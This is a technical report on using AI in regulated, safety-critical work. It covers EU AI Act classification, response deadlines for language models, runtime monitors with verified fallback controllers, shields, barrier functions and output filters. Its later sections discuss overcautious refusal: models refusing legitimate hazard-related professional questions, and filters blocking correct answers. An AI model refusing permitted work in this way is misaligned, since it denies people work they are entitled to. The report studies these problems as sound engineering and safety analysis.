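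In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's device rules that would move medical devices to Section B, as has since happened with machinery. The AI Act's requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical AI. The proposal needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and it had not become law by July 2026, when Regulation 2026/1744 still treated medical devices as Section A products. Changes to the risk classes of medical software could also affect which systems are high-risk, because software in the lowest class generally needs no independent assessment and so would not be high-risk.

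The July regulation makes a smaller concession to medicine. The Commission can waive an AI Act requirement where a Section A product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Bodies that already assess medical devices may also check the AI requirements if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should make a shortage of assessors less likely when the rules take effect.

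Neither annex covers spaceflight. Annex I lists laws on aircraft but not spacecraft, and space is not one of the eight areas in Annex III. A satellite operator could use a machine-learning model to avoid collisions without approval under the Act, though its insurer or the space agency paying for the mission may well ask for evidence that the model is safe.

The United States has no general list of high-risk AI. Each regulator applies its own law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches. Employers must follow OSHA's workplace rules, and grid operators must follow federal reliability standards. The regulators' authority usually depends on what a product does, whether or not it contains AI. They don't need to agree on the meaning of "safety component",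 and they can adapt their methods to the technology they know.

But gaps in the older laws become gaps for AI. In 2016 Congress narrowed the FDA's device rules to exclude some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An advisory tool can therefore be a high-risk AI system in Europe but not a medical device in the United States.

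### The incentive to keep AI advisory

Outside medicine, the European rules give developers good reason to keep AI out of the safety function. For example, an AI might decide how much power to send through a transformer, which can overheat and catch fire if overloaded. If nothing but the AI prevents overheating, the AI is a safety component. The developer can add a conventional relay that disconnects the transformer at a set temperature regardless of the AI's commands. The AI then looks like an optimiser with an independent backup, which is probably not high-risk under the draft.

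Most safety engineers would recommend the relay anyway, because it keeps the AI outside the safety function. The law therefore rewards good design here, which is probably the best argument for the Commission's approach.

The European Commission treats AI modules, including groups of AI agents that work together, as a single system if together they influence a decision in a high-risk use. Developers therefore cannot avoid the safety requirements just by dividing a system into parts that look harmless.

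Supporters of a narrow category can also point out that the grid has protections besides the AI Act. Operators already hold power plants and batteries in reserve to cover forecast errors, which were a problem long before AI, and they must follow the N-1 rule whichever software they use. If an AI forecast is more accurate on average than the method it replaces, rules that discourage operators from adopting it could make the grid less safe.

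This argument assumes that the other protections work against the errors that AI is likely to make. The relay in the example protects the transformer but not the customers. When it disconnects, the power flows through other equipment, which may overload and disconnect in turn. The region can lose its supply even if every relay works correctly. The draft focuses on the physical integrity of infrastructure and largely leaves out this kind of failure, although the AI Act's explanation for including infrastructure mentions disruption to social and economic life.

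Reserves have a similar weakness. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts in reserve and five electricity traders each make their own forecast. If one of them is wrong by 300 megawatts, the reserve covers it. If all five buy the same AI forecast and each is wrong by 300 megawatts in the same direction, the shortfall is 1,500 megawatts, more than the reserve can cover. Each trader might reasonably regard the forecast as a business tool, and a trader that is not a critical entity would be outside the rules even if the Commission changed its position on forecasting.

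The exclusion is reasonable when the reserves can absorb the forecast's worst plausible error. But someone has to work out what that error is, and the draft doesn't require the developer to do so, because the Commission excludes the forecast for being indirect, however large the error might be. Requiring the calculation would also be less burdensome than the term "high-risk" suggests, because the developer of a grid forecast would assess its own work. Biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor.

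## How response deadlines limit the choice of AI method

An AI system can give the right answer and still cause an accident if the answer comes too late. A system that acts on equipment has to respond within the time the equipment allows, whatever the system's failure target or legal class. This requirement alone rules out language models in many cases.

### Hard and soft deadlines

A hard deadline is a time limit that a system must always meet, because a late answer counts as a failure. Missing a soft deadline only makes the answer less useful. A maintenance report that arrives a minute late is a nuisance, but if a command to stop a power press arrives late, someone can lose a hand.

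Many presses have a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the ram when a hand breaks one of them. OSHA converts the press's stopping time into a distance by assuming that a hand moves at 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. If the ram stops 0.2 seconds after the hand breaks a beam, the curtain has to be more than 32 cm from the danger point. The 0.2 seconds must cover the sensor, the control system and the ram's stopping time under the worst conditions. If an engineer adds an AI model that usually takes 0.1 seconds to interpret the signal but occasionally takes 0.5, the curtain has to move back another 80 cm, because the distance must allow for the slow case.

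A computation's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware. Jitter, the variation in timing from one run to the next, matters even when no single answer is very late, because a controller that corrects a valve at irregular intervals may overshoot.

### Why average speed says little

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, tested a small image classifier on an Nvidia computer designed for use inside other equipment. The classifier had 100 milliseconds (ms) per image, a limit chosen to represent a medical device that works ten times a second. It took 14.5 ms on average on the main processor with nothing else running. When other programs kept the processor 25% busy, the average rose to 33.4 ms, a third of the limit, but the slowest 1% of runs took at least 111.4 ms. Under a heavier mix of computing, memory,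 disk and Bluetooth activity, the average reached 104 ms. The classifier's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delays.

A system that processes ten images a second and misses its deadline on 1% of runs produces 360 late answers an hour. If every late answer were dangerous, that rate would be 36 million times the upper limit for SIL 1.

On the same computer's graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, the classifier took 10.6 ms on average, and 99% of runs finished within 10.9 ms even under the heavy mix. Swami acknowledges that the GPU version also used different software and lower numerical precision, so the separate chip may not explain all of the improvement. Each condition also had only 5,000 runs, so even if none was late, the true rate of late answers could be as high as 6 in 10,000, or about 22 an hour.

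Engineers can instead try to calculate an upper limit on the running time. This is easier in one respect for a neural network that classifies images, because it does the same calculations for every picture. Its running time still varies, because the calculations compete for the chip's memory and processing units. According to *DARIS* (2025), a study of scheduling neural networks on GPUs, methods that predict the worst case often reduce how much work the chip can do or produce limits that are far too high. In *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculate a safe limit for GPU tasks whose steps and their order are known in advance. Their scheduling method also cut the worst-case time by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods.

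Redundancy makes the deadline harder to meet. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) points out that TR 5469 proposes a vote among several different neural networks, and that a safety-related answer has to be on time as well as correct. If the vote needs every network, it can't finish until the slowest one does.

### How much time each task allows

The shortest deadlines below come from a 2024 specification by the European standards body ETSI, which sets out what factories, power grids and hospitals need from 5G networks. These deadlines cover only message delivery, so the sensor, the computation and the machine need extra time. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021) gives the decision times of existing relays for automatic grid control.

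Grid operators have longer to decide how much each power plant should produce. The Texas operator sends new instructions every five minutes, according to ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025). *RTO in America*, from the US energy regulator FERC, gives 5 to 15 minutes as common intervals. Operators also choose which plants will run in each hour of the next day, as FERC's *Energy Markets* explains.

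Medicine has no standard figure for response deadlines. The FDA holds that clinicians may be unable to review software's reasoning independently when a decision is time-critical, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* includes one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA regulates this software as a medical device, so a short deadline can also change a product's legal status.

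No one can steer a Mars rover live because of the signal delay, and mission teams plan its route a day at a time, as Space.com reported in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*.

| Task | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a machine's movements | 0.5 to 2 ms per message | ETSI |
| Robotic surgery | Under 2 ms per message on site; under 20 ms at a distance | ETSI |
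| Deciding to disconnect a faulty power line | 2 to 5 ms in modern relays | Dagle and Schoenwald |
| Sending an emergency stop from a mobile control panel | Under 8 ms per message | ETSI |
| Comparing the current at two ends of a power line | 5 to 15 ms per message | ETSI |
| Controlling a continuous industrial process | 10 ms or more per message | ETSI |
| First response to a change in grid frequency | About 50 ms per message | ETSI |
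| Stopping a press with a light curtain 32 cm away | 200 ms in total | Calculated from OSHA |
| Central adjustment of power plants to hold grid frequency | About 4 seconds between updates | Dagle and Schoenwald |
| Grid dispatch | 5 to 15 minutes | FERC |
| Clinical review of a 24-hour risk prediction | Hours at most | Inferred from Hardian Health |
| Planning a Mars rover's drive | About a day | Space.com |
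| Scheduling power plants for the next day | About a day | FERC |

### How long a language model takes

A language model reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The delay before a person or machine can act on the complete answer is:

total delay = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second) + time for checks

Suppose a language model takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first token and then generates 50 tokens a second, and an output filter takes another 0.2 seconds. A 100-token answer then takes 0.4 + 100/50 + 0.2 = 2.6 seconds. Real systems can be slower. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) measured large models running on central servers, and the slowest 5% of answers took at least 4.07 to 4.77 seconds, depending on the model.

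A delay of 2.6 seconds is too long for the press and every task above it in the table. A light curtain that relied on a model with this delay would have to stand more than four metres from the ram. Such a model could in theory adjust power plants every four seconds, but an answer of 170 tokens would take up that whole interval.

Grid dispatch allows far more time. In five minutes the model could write almost 15,000 tokens, enough for a long chain of reasoning before the answer, though some of that time must go to checking that the schedule satisfies the N-1 rule. Rover planning has an even looser deadline. NASA reported that Perseverance drove on 8 and 10 December 2025 along waypoints that a generative AI model chose.

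### Measured delays of output filters

An output filter's speed depends heavily on how much text it writes. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that text-generating filters with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters take about 200 to 600 ms. Small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity take about 45 to 90 ms, but each works only with the model it was built for.

Fast filters may be less accurate. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that filters that write out their reasoning perform much better than filters that classify a text in one pass, but are too slow for heavy traffic. The paper's own filter reasons in internal numbers instead of words. It matched the accuracy of a filter with written reasoning and ran 12.9 times faster, but people cannot read this kind of reasoning directly. *RealGuard* (2026) adds a component that translates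 it into text for auditors, which takes another 218 to 245 ms. By comparison, plain classification took 29 ms with a 1-billion-parameter model and 68 ms with an 8-billion-parameter model.

A system can also send the verdict before the explanation. *Protect* (2025) delivers its verdict in a median of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images, and the explanation follows while the system is acting on the verdict.

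Filters are also slow on some requests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a filter that took a median of 41 ms and a mean of 53 ms, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms, eight times the median. The transport study set a limit of 150 ms for its safety checks and reports that 95% of requests finished within 118 ms. It concludes that such checks can meet real-time requirements, but this figure covers only 95% of requests, and the large models behind the checks needed seconds.

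Published filter results usually go no higher than the 99th percentile. ETSI's target for an emergency stop link is 99.999999% availability, which allows about a third of a second of downtime a year.

Conventional checks are much faster because they are so simple. Some messages between protection devices in an electricity substation must arrive within 3 ms. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) tested message authentication combined with fixed rules for detecting intrusions. Together they took 0.54 ms on average and at most 0.88 ms.

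### Why the worst case is hard to bound

Nobody knows the length of an answer until the model finishes it. If the model in the example writes 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the delay grows from 2.6 to 20.6 seconds. A slight change in the question can cause this, for example if the model starts listing exceptions. The method of Zhang, Cui and colleagues can only be used if the steps are known in advance, which is impossible when their number depends on the answer. A cap on answer length would at least set a maximum number of steps.

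Shared servers add a delay that the customer cannot see or control. Providers group requests into batches to use their chips efficiently, but *DARIS* notes that real-time systems usually cannot do this because they have to handle each task immediately. A request that takes half a second at night may have to wait behind other customers' requests in the afternoon.

The network also makes response times vary. ETSI calls communication deterministic if its delay stays within a set bound, and for process control it also requires the interval between messages to stay within 5% of its target. A factory can build its own network to meet these limits, but a connection to a distant data centre over the public internet normally has no such guarantee. Messages can be lost even when the average delay is short.

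### Ways to meet a deadline

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can be much faster. Timings in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) imply that a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 10 ms per token and one with 70 billion about 100 ms, so a 100-token answer takes about one second instead of ten. The filter in that study has 1 billion parameters, takes less than 4 ms per decision, and can check an answer while the larger model is still generating it.

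A small model has less capacity than the large one and is most likely to differ from it in situations that were rare in its training, so its developers have to test it as a new product. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) describes a more radical version of this approach, in which a large model helps to train a team of robots and each robot then carries only a much smaller model. The paper gives no measured delays for this design, and its review of manufacturing applications found no language model proven in strict real-time control.

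Running the model on site avoids delays from the internet connection and other customers' traffic. However, the operator has to buy and maintain the hardware, and may have to use a less capable model. Swami's experiment ran entirely on local hardware and still missed its deadline, so the model also needs a processor that other programs cannot slow down.

Code that checks a model's answers can make up for some of the lost capability. In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) has language models draft engineering specifications, while ordinary code tests each draft against fixed rules and reports exactly which limit it breaks. The model then tries again. The method works with modest models that a company can run behind its own firewall, which helps regulated companies that cannot use cloud services. But each new attempt takes time, and Zhang tested the method only on offline design tasks, where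 a few extra rounds do no harm.

A system with a prepared response can act faster than anyone could work out what to do. For example, if one of the power lines between the Pacific Northwest and California fails while the others are heavily loaded, power can shift to weaker lines further east and overload them. Engineers study such failures beforehand and prepare a response for each, which Dagle and Schoenwald call a remedial action scheme. When a line fails, the scheme cuts output from hydroelectric plants in the north and switches off water pumps in California. A language model could help prepare these plans, since it would have minutes or days to do so.

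Dagle and Schoenwald warn that this approach requires engineers to find responses to an exhaustive set of scenarios under uncertain conditions. They suggest research into schemes that respond in proportion to what sensors measure, whatever caused the disturbance. Such a scheme would not need a list of failures, but it would be a fast conventional controller without a language model.

Shorter answers reduce the delay. If the model in the worked example only had to choose one of ten approved actions, each represented by a single token, the delay would fall from 2.6 to 0.62 seconds. The remaining time is needed to read the prompt and run the filter. The operator would not see a reason for the choice. Cutting off a longer answer at a fixed length is riskier, because the missing part may contain the condition under which the instruction is safe.

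A response deadline can also limit input length. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that outputs a single token, either allow or block, and aims to answer 90% of requests within 100 ms. It rejects over-long prompts, about 2.1% of traffic, without processing them. In a regulated plant, the longest prompts may well be those that include pages from an approved manual, so the same rule could reject the best-supported questions.

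The language model can also only set goals for a conventional controller and stay out of the fast control loop. In the three-layer design that Bahrpeyma and Reichelt propose, a language model interprets the situation and suggests goals, quick learned controllers coordinate the machines, and conventional controllers and monitors enforce the safety and timing limits. They know of no manufacturing system that combines all three layers with a shared simulation of the plant.

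The grid already divides its work in a similar way without AI. A control centre sends new targets to power plants every few seconds, while each plant's governor reacts to frequency changes within a fraction of a second using its own measurements. If communication fails, the plants keep following their last targets. Dagle and Schoenwald expect the grid to keep running for a while in that state, but at growing risk.

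If a language model took the control centre's place, a late answer would leave the fast conventional controller working towards an old goal, which is usually acceptable for a time. Only the conventional controller would then have to meet the hard deadline, and engineers know how to bound its response time. The drawback is that the language model cannot help in the first seconds of an emergency. Each goal also needs an expiry time, because a production rate that was sensible before a cooling pump failed may be dangerous a minute later.

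## Keeping a verified fallback controller in charge of safety

A conventional controller that always responds on time will still carry out a dangerous goal if nothing checks the goal. Engineers who want to use an AI they cannot verify often add a monitor, which checks each action before it reaches the equipment, and a simpler fallback controller, which takes over when the monitor finds an action unsafe. They call this runtime assurance, because the protection works while the equipment is running and requires no proof about the AI. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

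### How control passes to the fallback

The AI reads the sensors and proposes an action. The monitor uses a model of the equipment to predict the state that would follow and checks whether the fallback could still keep the equipment within its limits from there. If it could, a switch passes the AI's action to the equipment; otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's command. The cycle repeats, often many times a second.

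The monitor has to keep the equipment in recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting there, can keep the equipment safe from then on. Equipment can be within its limits now and still be in a state that is not recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

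Engineers can calculate these states in advance, which makes each check fast, but the calculation becomes impractical for equipment with many interacting variables. At each step, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback until the simulated equipment reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill. This takes computing time, and the forecast becomes less accurate further into the future. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that analyse the equipment's future behaviour within the computing time available.

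The failure target then applies to the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the sensors they use, and developers can change the AI without verifying those parts again.

The US Air Force has used the same design to protect human pilots, with the pilot as the controller that cannot be verified. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

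### A battery that must stay below 60 °C

Suppose an AI controls how hard a battery works. The battery must stay below 60 °C and heats by at most 0.5 °C per second. The monitor reads the temperature once a second, and the battery does not start to cool until 4 seconds after the fallback's command.

During those 4 seconds the battery can warm by another 2 °C, so it is recoverable only below 58 °C. But a monitor that waits for a reading of 58 °C will be too late. It would accept a reading of 57.8 °C, the next reading could be 58.3 °C, and the battery could then peak at 60.3 °C. The monitor has to allow for the second between readings as well:

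switching temperature = 60 − 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 57.5 °C

If a reading is below 57.5 °C, the next one will be below 58 °C, which leaves the fallback enough time.

The designer must also decide when the AI gets control back. If the switch happens as soon as the temperature drops below 57.5 °C, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds and wear out the equipment. The fallback could instead stay in charge until the battery cools to 50 °C. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to a learned controller only when the system is safe and stable.

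### From factory upgrades to aviation standards

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that factories could upgrade software without stopping production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to adopt it because the last change to the control program had shut the process down.

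A majority vote among three copies of the software would not have helped. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the old copy even when they share a new bug. Simplex lets the new controller act as long as it respects the safety limits. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it. They also suggest giving the safety controller priority on the processor so that a runaway program cannot delay it.

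Sha presented the idea more generally in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Boeing used a similar design in the 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747.

The most specific standard is for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an "input manager" that checks the data they receive. All four must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but the AI does not have to. Manufacturers can upgrade the AI after certification with fewer changes to the approval. ASTM lists this edition as active.

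Other industries have fewer requirements to follow. TR 5469 covers switching to another controller and keeping an AI within fixed limits, but only as advice. According to *GURU* (2026), the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing their joint standard for machine learning in aviation.

### Shields

Many AI controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safe behaviour afterwards. A shield removes unsafe actions from the AI's options before it chooses. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published a way to build shields automatically from a formal statement of the safety rules.

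The computer starts with every state that the rules permit. It removes any state in which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. Call the remaining set W. In state s, the shield then allows only these actions:

A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state after a is in W}

Suppose a cart must not cross a line on the floor. At the start of each second, it speeds up by 1 metre per second, slows by 1 or holds its speed, then travels at that speed until the next second. A cart 2 metres from the line at 3 metres per second can slow to 2 and reach the line without crossing it, but it will cross in the next second even if it slows again. The computer therefore removes that state from W.

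Now take a cart 4 metres away at 2 metres per second. Speeding up would leave it 1 metre from the line at 3 metres per second, so the shield removes that action. If the AI would have sped up with a probability of 70%, held its speed with 20% and slowed with 10%, the shield can rescale the last two to 67% and 33%:

π_shield(a|s) = π(a|s) ÷ (total probability of the actions in A_safe(s))

The guarantee depends on the list of states, which quickly becomes too long. A machine with ten variables, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ states.

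### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the list of states and changes the AI's action as little as possible. The designer defines a safety margin h(x), which depends on the state x of the equipment. The margin is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step, a filter chooses the action u that is closest to the AI's proposal u_AI and still keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

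minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the edge, but at the edge it requires dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin cannot shrink further.

For the battery, leave out the cooling delay and let u be the heating rate. The margin is h = 60 − T, where T is the temperature, so dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 0.1h, the condition becomes:

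u ≤ 0.1 × (60 − T)

If the AI commands a warming rate of 0.5 °C per second, the filter changes nothing up to 55 °C. It cuts the rate to 0.2 °C per second at 58 °C and to zero at 60 °C. Warming from 55 to 59 °C therefore takes about 16 seconds instead of 8. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter would not act until 59 °C, but would then have to cut the rate more sharply. A real filter would also have to use a temperature forecast because of the delay.

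The action has to affect the margin directly. A robot's brakes change its speed at once but its distance from a wall only afterwards, so distance alone will not work as a margin. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, a suitable margin is h = 2d − v², where d is the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second. This reaches zero when the robot needs all the remaining distance to stop.

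### What the tests found

Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle and compared two switching designs with two barrier designs. All four kept the vehicle within similar regions, though the barrier designs were slightly more cautious. In one switching design, the fallback's predicted path crossed the limit because the monitor makes its prediction one step after the proposed action. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to address this.

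The fallback can be a learned model if the monitor checks its plans too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks instead of proving in advance that the fallback is safe. One way is to keep the last plan that passed and follow it whenever the fallback fails to find a new one. Mehmood and colleagues proved their design safe and applied it to groups of simulated F-16s, where neural networks avoided collisions despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. The proof holds only as far as the simulated aircraft behave like real ones.

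A fallback that takes over often may protect people but waste the AI's abilities. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the AI after it proposes something unsafe and later return control to it. They report that this makes the AI safer without greatly reducing its performance. But the model then keeps changing in service, which TR 5469 accepts only when the AI has no effect on the safety function.

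Experience with Auto GCAS is more persuasive because it comes from real flights, but it may not carry over to AI. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If that means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it would qualify for SIL 1. That level of protection is valuable for pilots, who rarely pass out, but if an AI proposed one fatal action a day, the same protection would fail about once every 50 days.

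### Where the protection fails

**The physical model can be wrong.** An ageing battery might heat by 0.7 °C per second instead of the modelled 0.5. From just under 57.5 °C, it could then reach almost 61 °C even though every part of the system worked as designed. Engineers can require the safety condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, but someone has to choose that range.

**Bad sensors** can keep the fallback from protecting the system or make the fallback itself dangerous. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the battery can also reach 61 °C. If the thermometer sticks at 50 °C, the fallback never takes over. A faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not act when it detects a failure in equipment it relies on. ASTM's input manager compares measurements to catch such faults, but it can miss a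 fault that two sensors share because their readings will match.

**Needless switching.** The system has to switch to the fallback at 60 − 1 − 0.7 × 5 = 55.5 °C to allow for both the faster heating and the sensor error. If the battery normally runs at 56 °C, the fallback will take over in ordinary use. People then disable the protection, as they do with interlocks on a press. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these tests, they counted an automatic pull-up as acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

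Safety limits can conflict. For example, a drone may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two hazards, the drone may avoid the ground by flying out of the area. A single monitor for both can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers have stated in terms of measurements, so it can miss hazards that nobody measures. For example, a monitor that checks a battery's average temperature can miss a short circuit in one damaged cell. The problem is worse with language models because much of their output is advice. A monitor can block a command that wrongly sets a pipe's pressure to 16 bar, but if the model recommends the wrong material for a seal, no reading will change until the seal fails. Rule-based checks on the text may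 catch some of these errors, but they can't replace a physical limit.

### When stopping is not safe

ASTM distinguishes fallbacks that "fail safe" from those that "fail functional", which keep the system working at a reduced level. A factory robot usually needs only to fail safe, but the other three systems below have to keep operating at some level.

| System | What the fallback can do | How long that is safe | What the monitor has to preserve |
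|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Stop | Usually indefinitely, unless someone is trapped or a load can fall | Enough distance to brake |
| Electricity grid | Return to conventional scheduling and automatic control | As long as there is enough generating capacity | Spare capacity and lines that can carry it |
| Patient with an insulin pump | Return to a dose rate set by a clinician | Hours, or until the patient's needs change | Room for the insulin already injected to take effect |
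| Spacecraft during a landing | Finish the landing with simpler guidance, or abort | Seconds to minutes | Enough fuel, height and time for either option |

The battery calculation also applies to the grid, but over hours. Suppose demand can rise by 500 megawatts an hour, the operator checks the schedule hourly, and an idle power plant takes four hours to start. The grid then needs 500 × (1 + 4) = 2,500 megawatts of spare capacity that can respond sooner. If an AI has scheduled less than that to save money, handing control back to the conventional system in the evening will not prevent a shortage caused by a decision at midday. The monitor therefore has to check the schedule as well as the grid's current frequency and voltage.

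Stopping treatment can be as dangerous for a patient as continuing it. Stopping an insulin pump protects against low blood sugar, although insulin already under the skin keeps working. But without insulin, someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours. Phan and colleagues included an artificial pancreas among their test cases. Its measurements are more useful than those in most of medicine, where no sensor can detect whether a patient has received the wrong treatment.

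Fast-moving spacecraft have a safe state more often than one might expect. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that had to stay at least half a kilometre from another one. Its fallback controller steers it onto a path that circles the other craft without using the engine. The remaining fuel counts as part of the spacecraft's state, because it needs enough to reach that path. A spacecraft that is landing has no such path, and below a certain height it no longer has the fuel or time to climb away, so the fallback has to be able to land it.

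### Official advice on AI and safety decisions

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against using language models for safety decisions. The guidance does not rule out a language model that proposes actions for a verified monitor to check, since the monitor then makes the safety decision. *GURU* uses this arrangement, in which a rules engine chooses between learned agents and validated conventional software.

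The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Each operator should set its own thresholds in advance for how poor the AI's output can become before this happens, and should update its existing safety procedures to cover AI failures and how to bypass the AI. The AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, which in a power grid requires a fallback that keeps the supply running.

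They also recommend limiting an AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Manual control depends on skills that people lose if the AI normally does the work, and even a skilled operator may be too slow. If a person needed 60 seconds to notice the battery's temperature and respond, the switching temperature would be 60 − 0.5 × (1 + 60 + 4) = 27.5 °C. On a hot day, the operator would have to take over before the battery had done any work.

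## Adapting language model safeguards to regulated work

Physical monitors cannot check written advice, so developers have to rely on safeguards that act on the text. The usual text safeguards must be adapted to catch wrong answers to ordinary professional questions.

### Which questions to refuse

Legitimate questions in regulated work often sound like the harmful requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. A plant chemist setting an alarm, for example, may ask what concentration of chlorine is lethal. *SciHazard* (2026) includes 600 questions of this kind. They use the vocabulary of hazardous questions but concern defence, detection or emergency response, so refusing them is overcautious.

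A regulated product also has to refuse some questions that a general chatbot would answer. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that helps staff use a clinical research platform. If someone asks it to recommend a treatment, it should decline even if its answer would be correct, because medical advice is outside its approved purpose. General safety training is unlikely to cover this limit, so the developer has to define it.

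Regulated companies usually have written policies, and *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains models directly from such documents. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method improved medical safety while largely preserving medical ability, and it produced the least harmful answers of the methods compared on two legal benchmarks.

A model can also ask for missing information before it decides whether to refuse. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained an image-and-text model to do this. The trained model refused 19.7% of harmless requests that looked unsafe, compared with 24.6% for the original model and 38.4% for one trained with a more cautious method. Users can lie about their reasons, but a company can reduce this risk by checking their job role at login.

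### What a filter has to catch

A filter for drug information has to catch wrong units, wrong dosing intervals and missing warnings. Suppose the approved instructions for a drug are to give 5 mg every 8 hours, and never to patients with kidney disease. An answer of "5 g" has the wrong unit, and "5 mg every 4 hours" doubles the daily dose. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the warning is also an error, even though it contains no false statement.

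Omissions are the hardest to catch because the filter needs a description of what a complete answer contains. Zhou counts an omission as an error if a competent expert would consider the missing fact necessary, so someone with that expertise has to list the necessary facts for each type of question.

Even a good filter lets some wrong answers through and blocks some good ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are wrong. A filter that catches 95% of the wrong answers but also blocks 2% of the good ones would miss 5 wrong answers and block 198 good ones.

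| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 95 | 100 |

With the filter, about 1 in 1,900 answers that reach users is wrong, down from 1 in 100. But about two-thirds of the answers the filter blocks are correct.

If an expert takes five minutes to review each blocked answer, the 198 needless blocks take 16.5 hours to review. Such blocks can also do harm, for example when a nurse has to wait for a correct dose in an emergency. In mental health support, *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) warns that refusals can add to people's distress or make it harder for them to get care. Staff may also start to bypass the filter.

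How much harm the five missed errors do depends on how people use the answers. A wrong menu path in an office program wastes a few minutes, but a wrong dose can kill. If the 10,000 answers cover a year and every missed error is dangerous, the system fails dangerously 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is 57 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Such a filter can't be the only protection when a wrong answer could injure someone.

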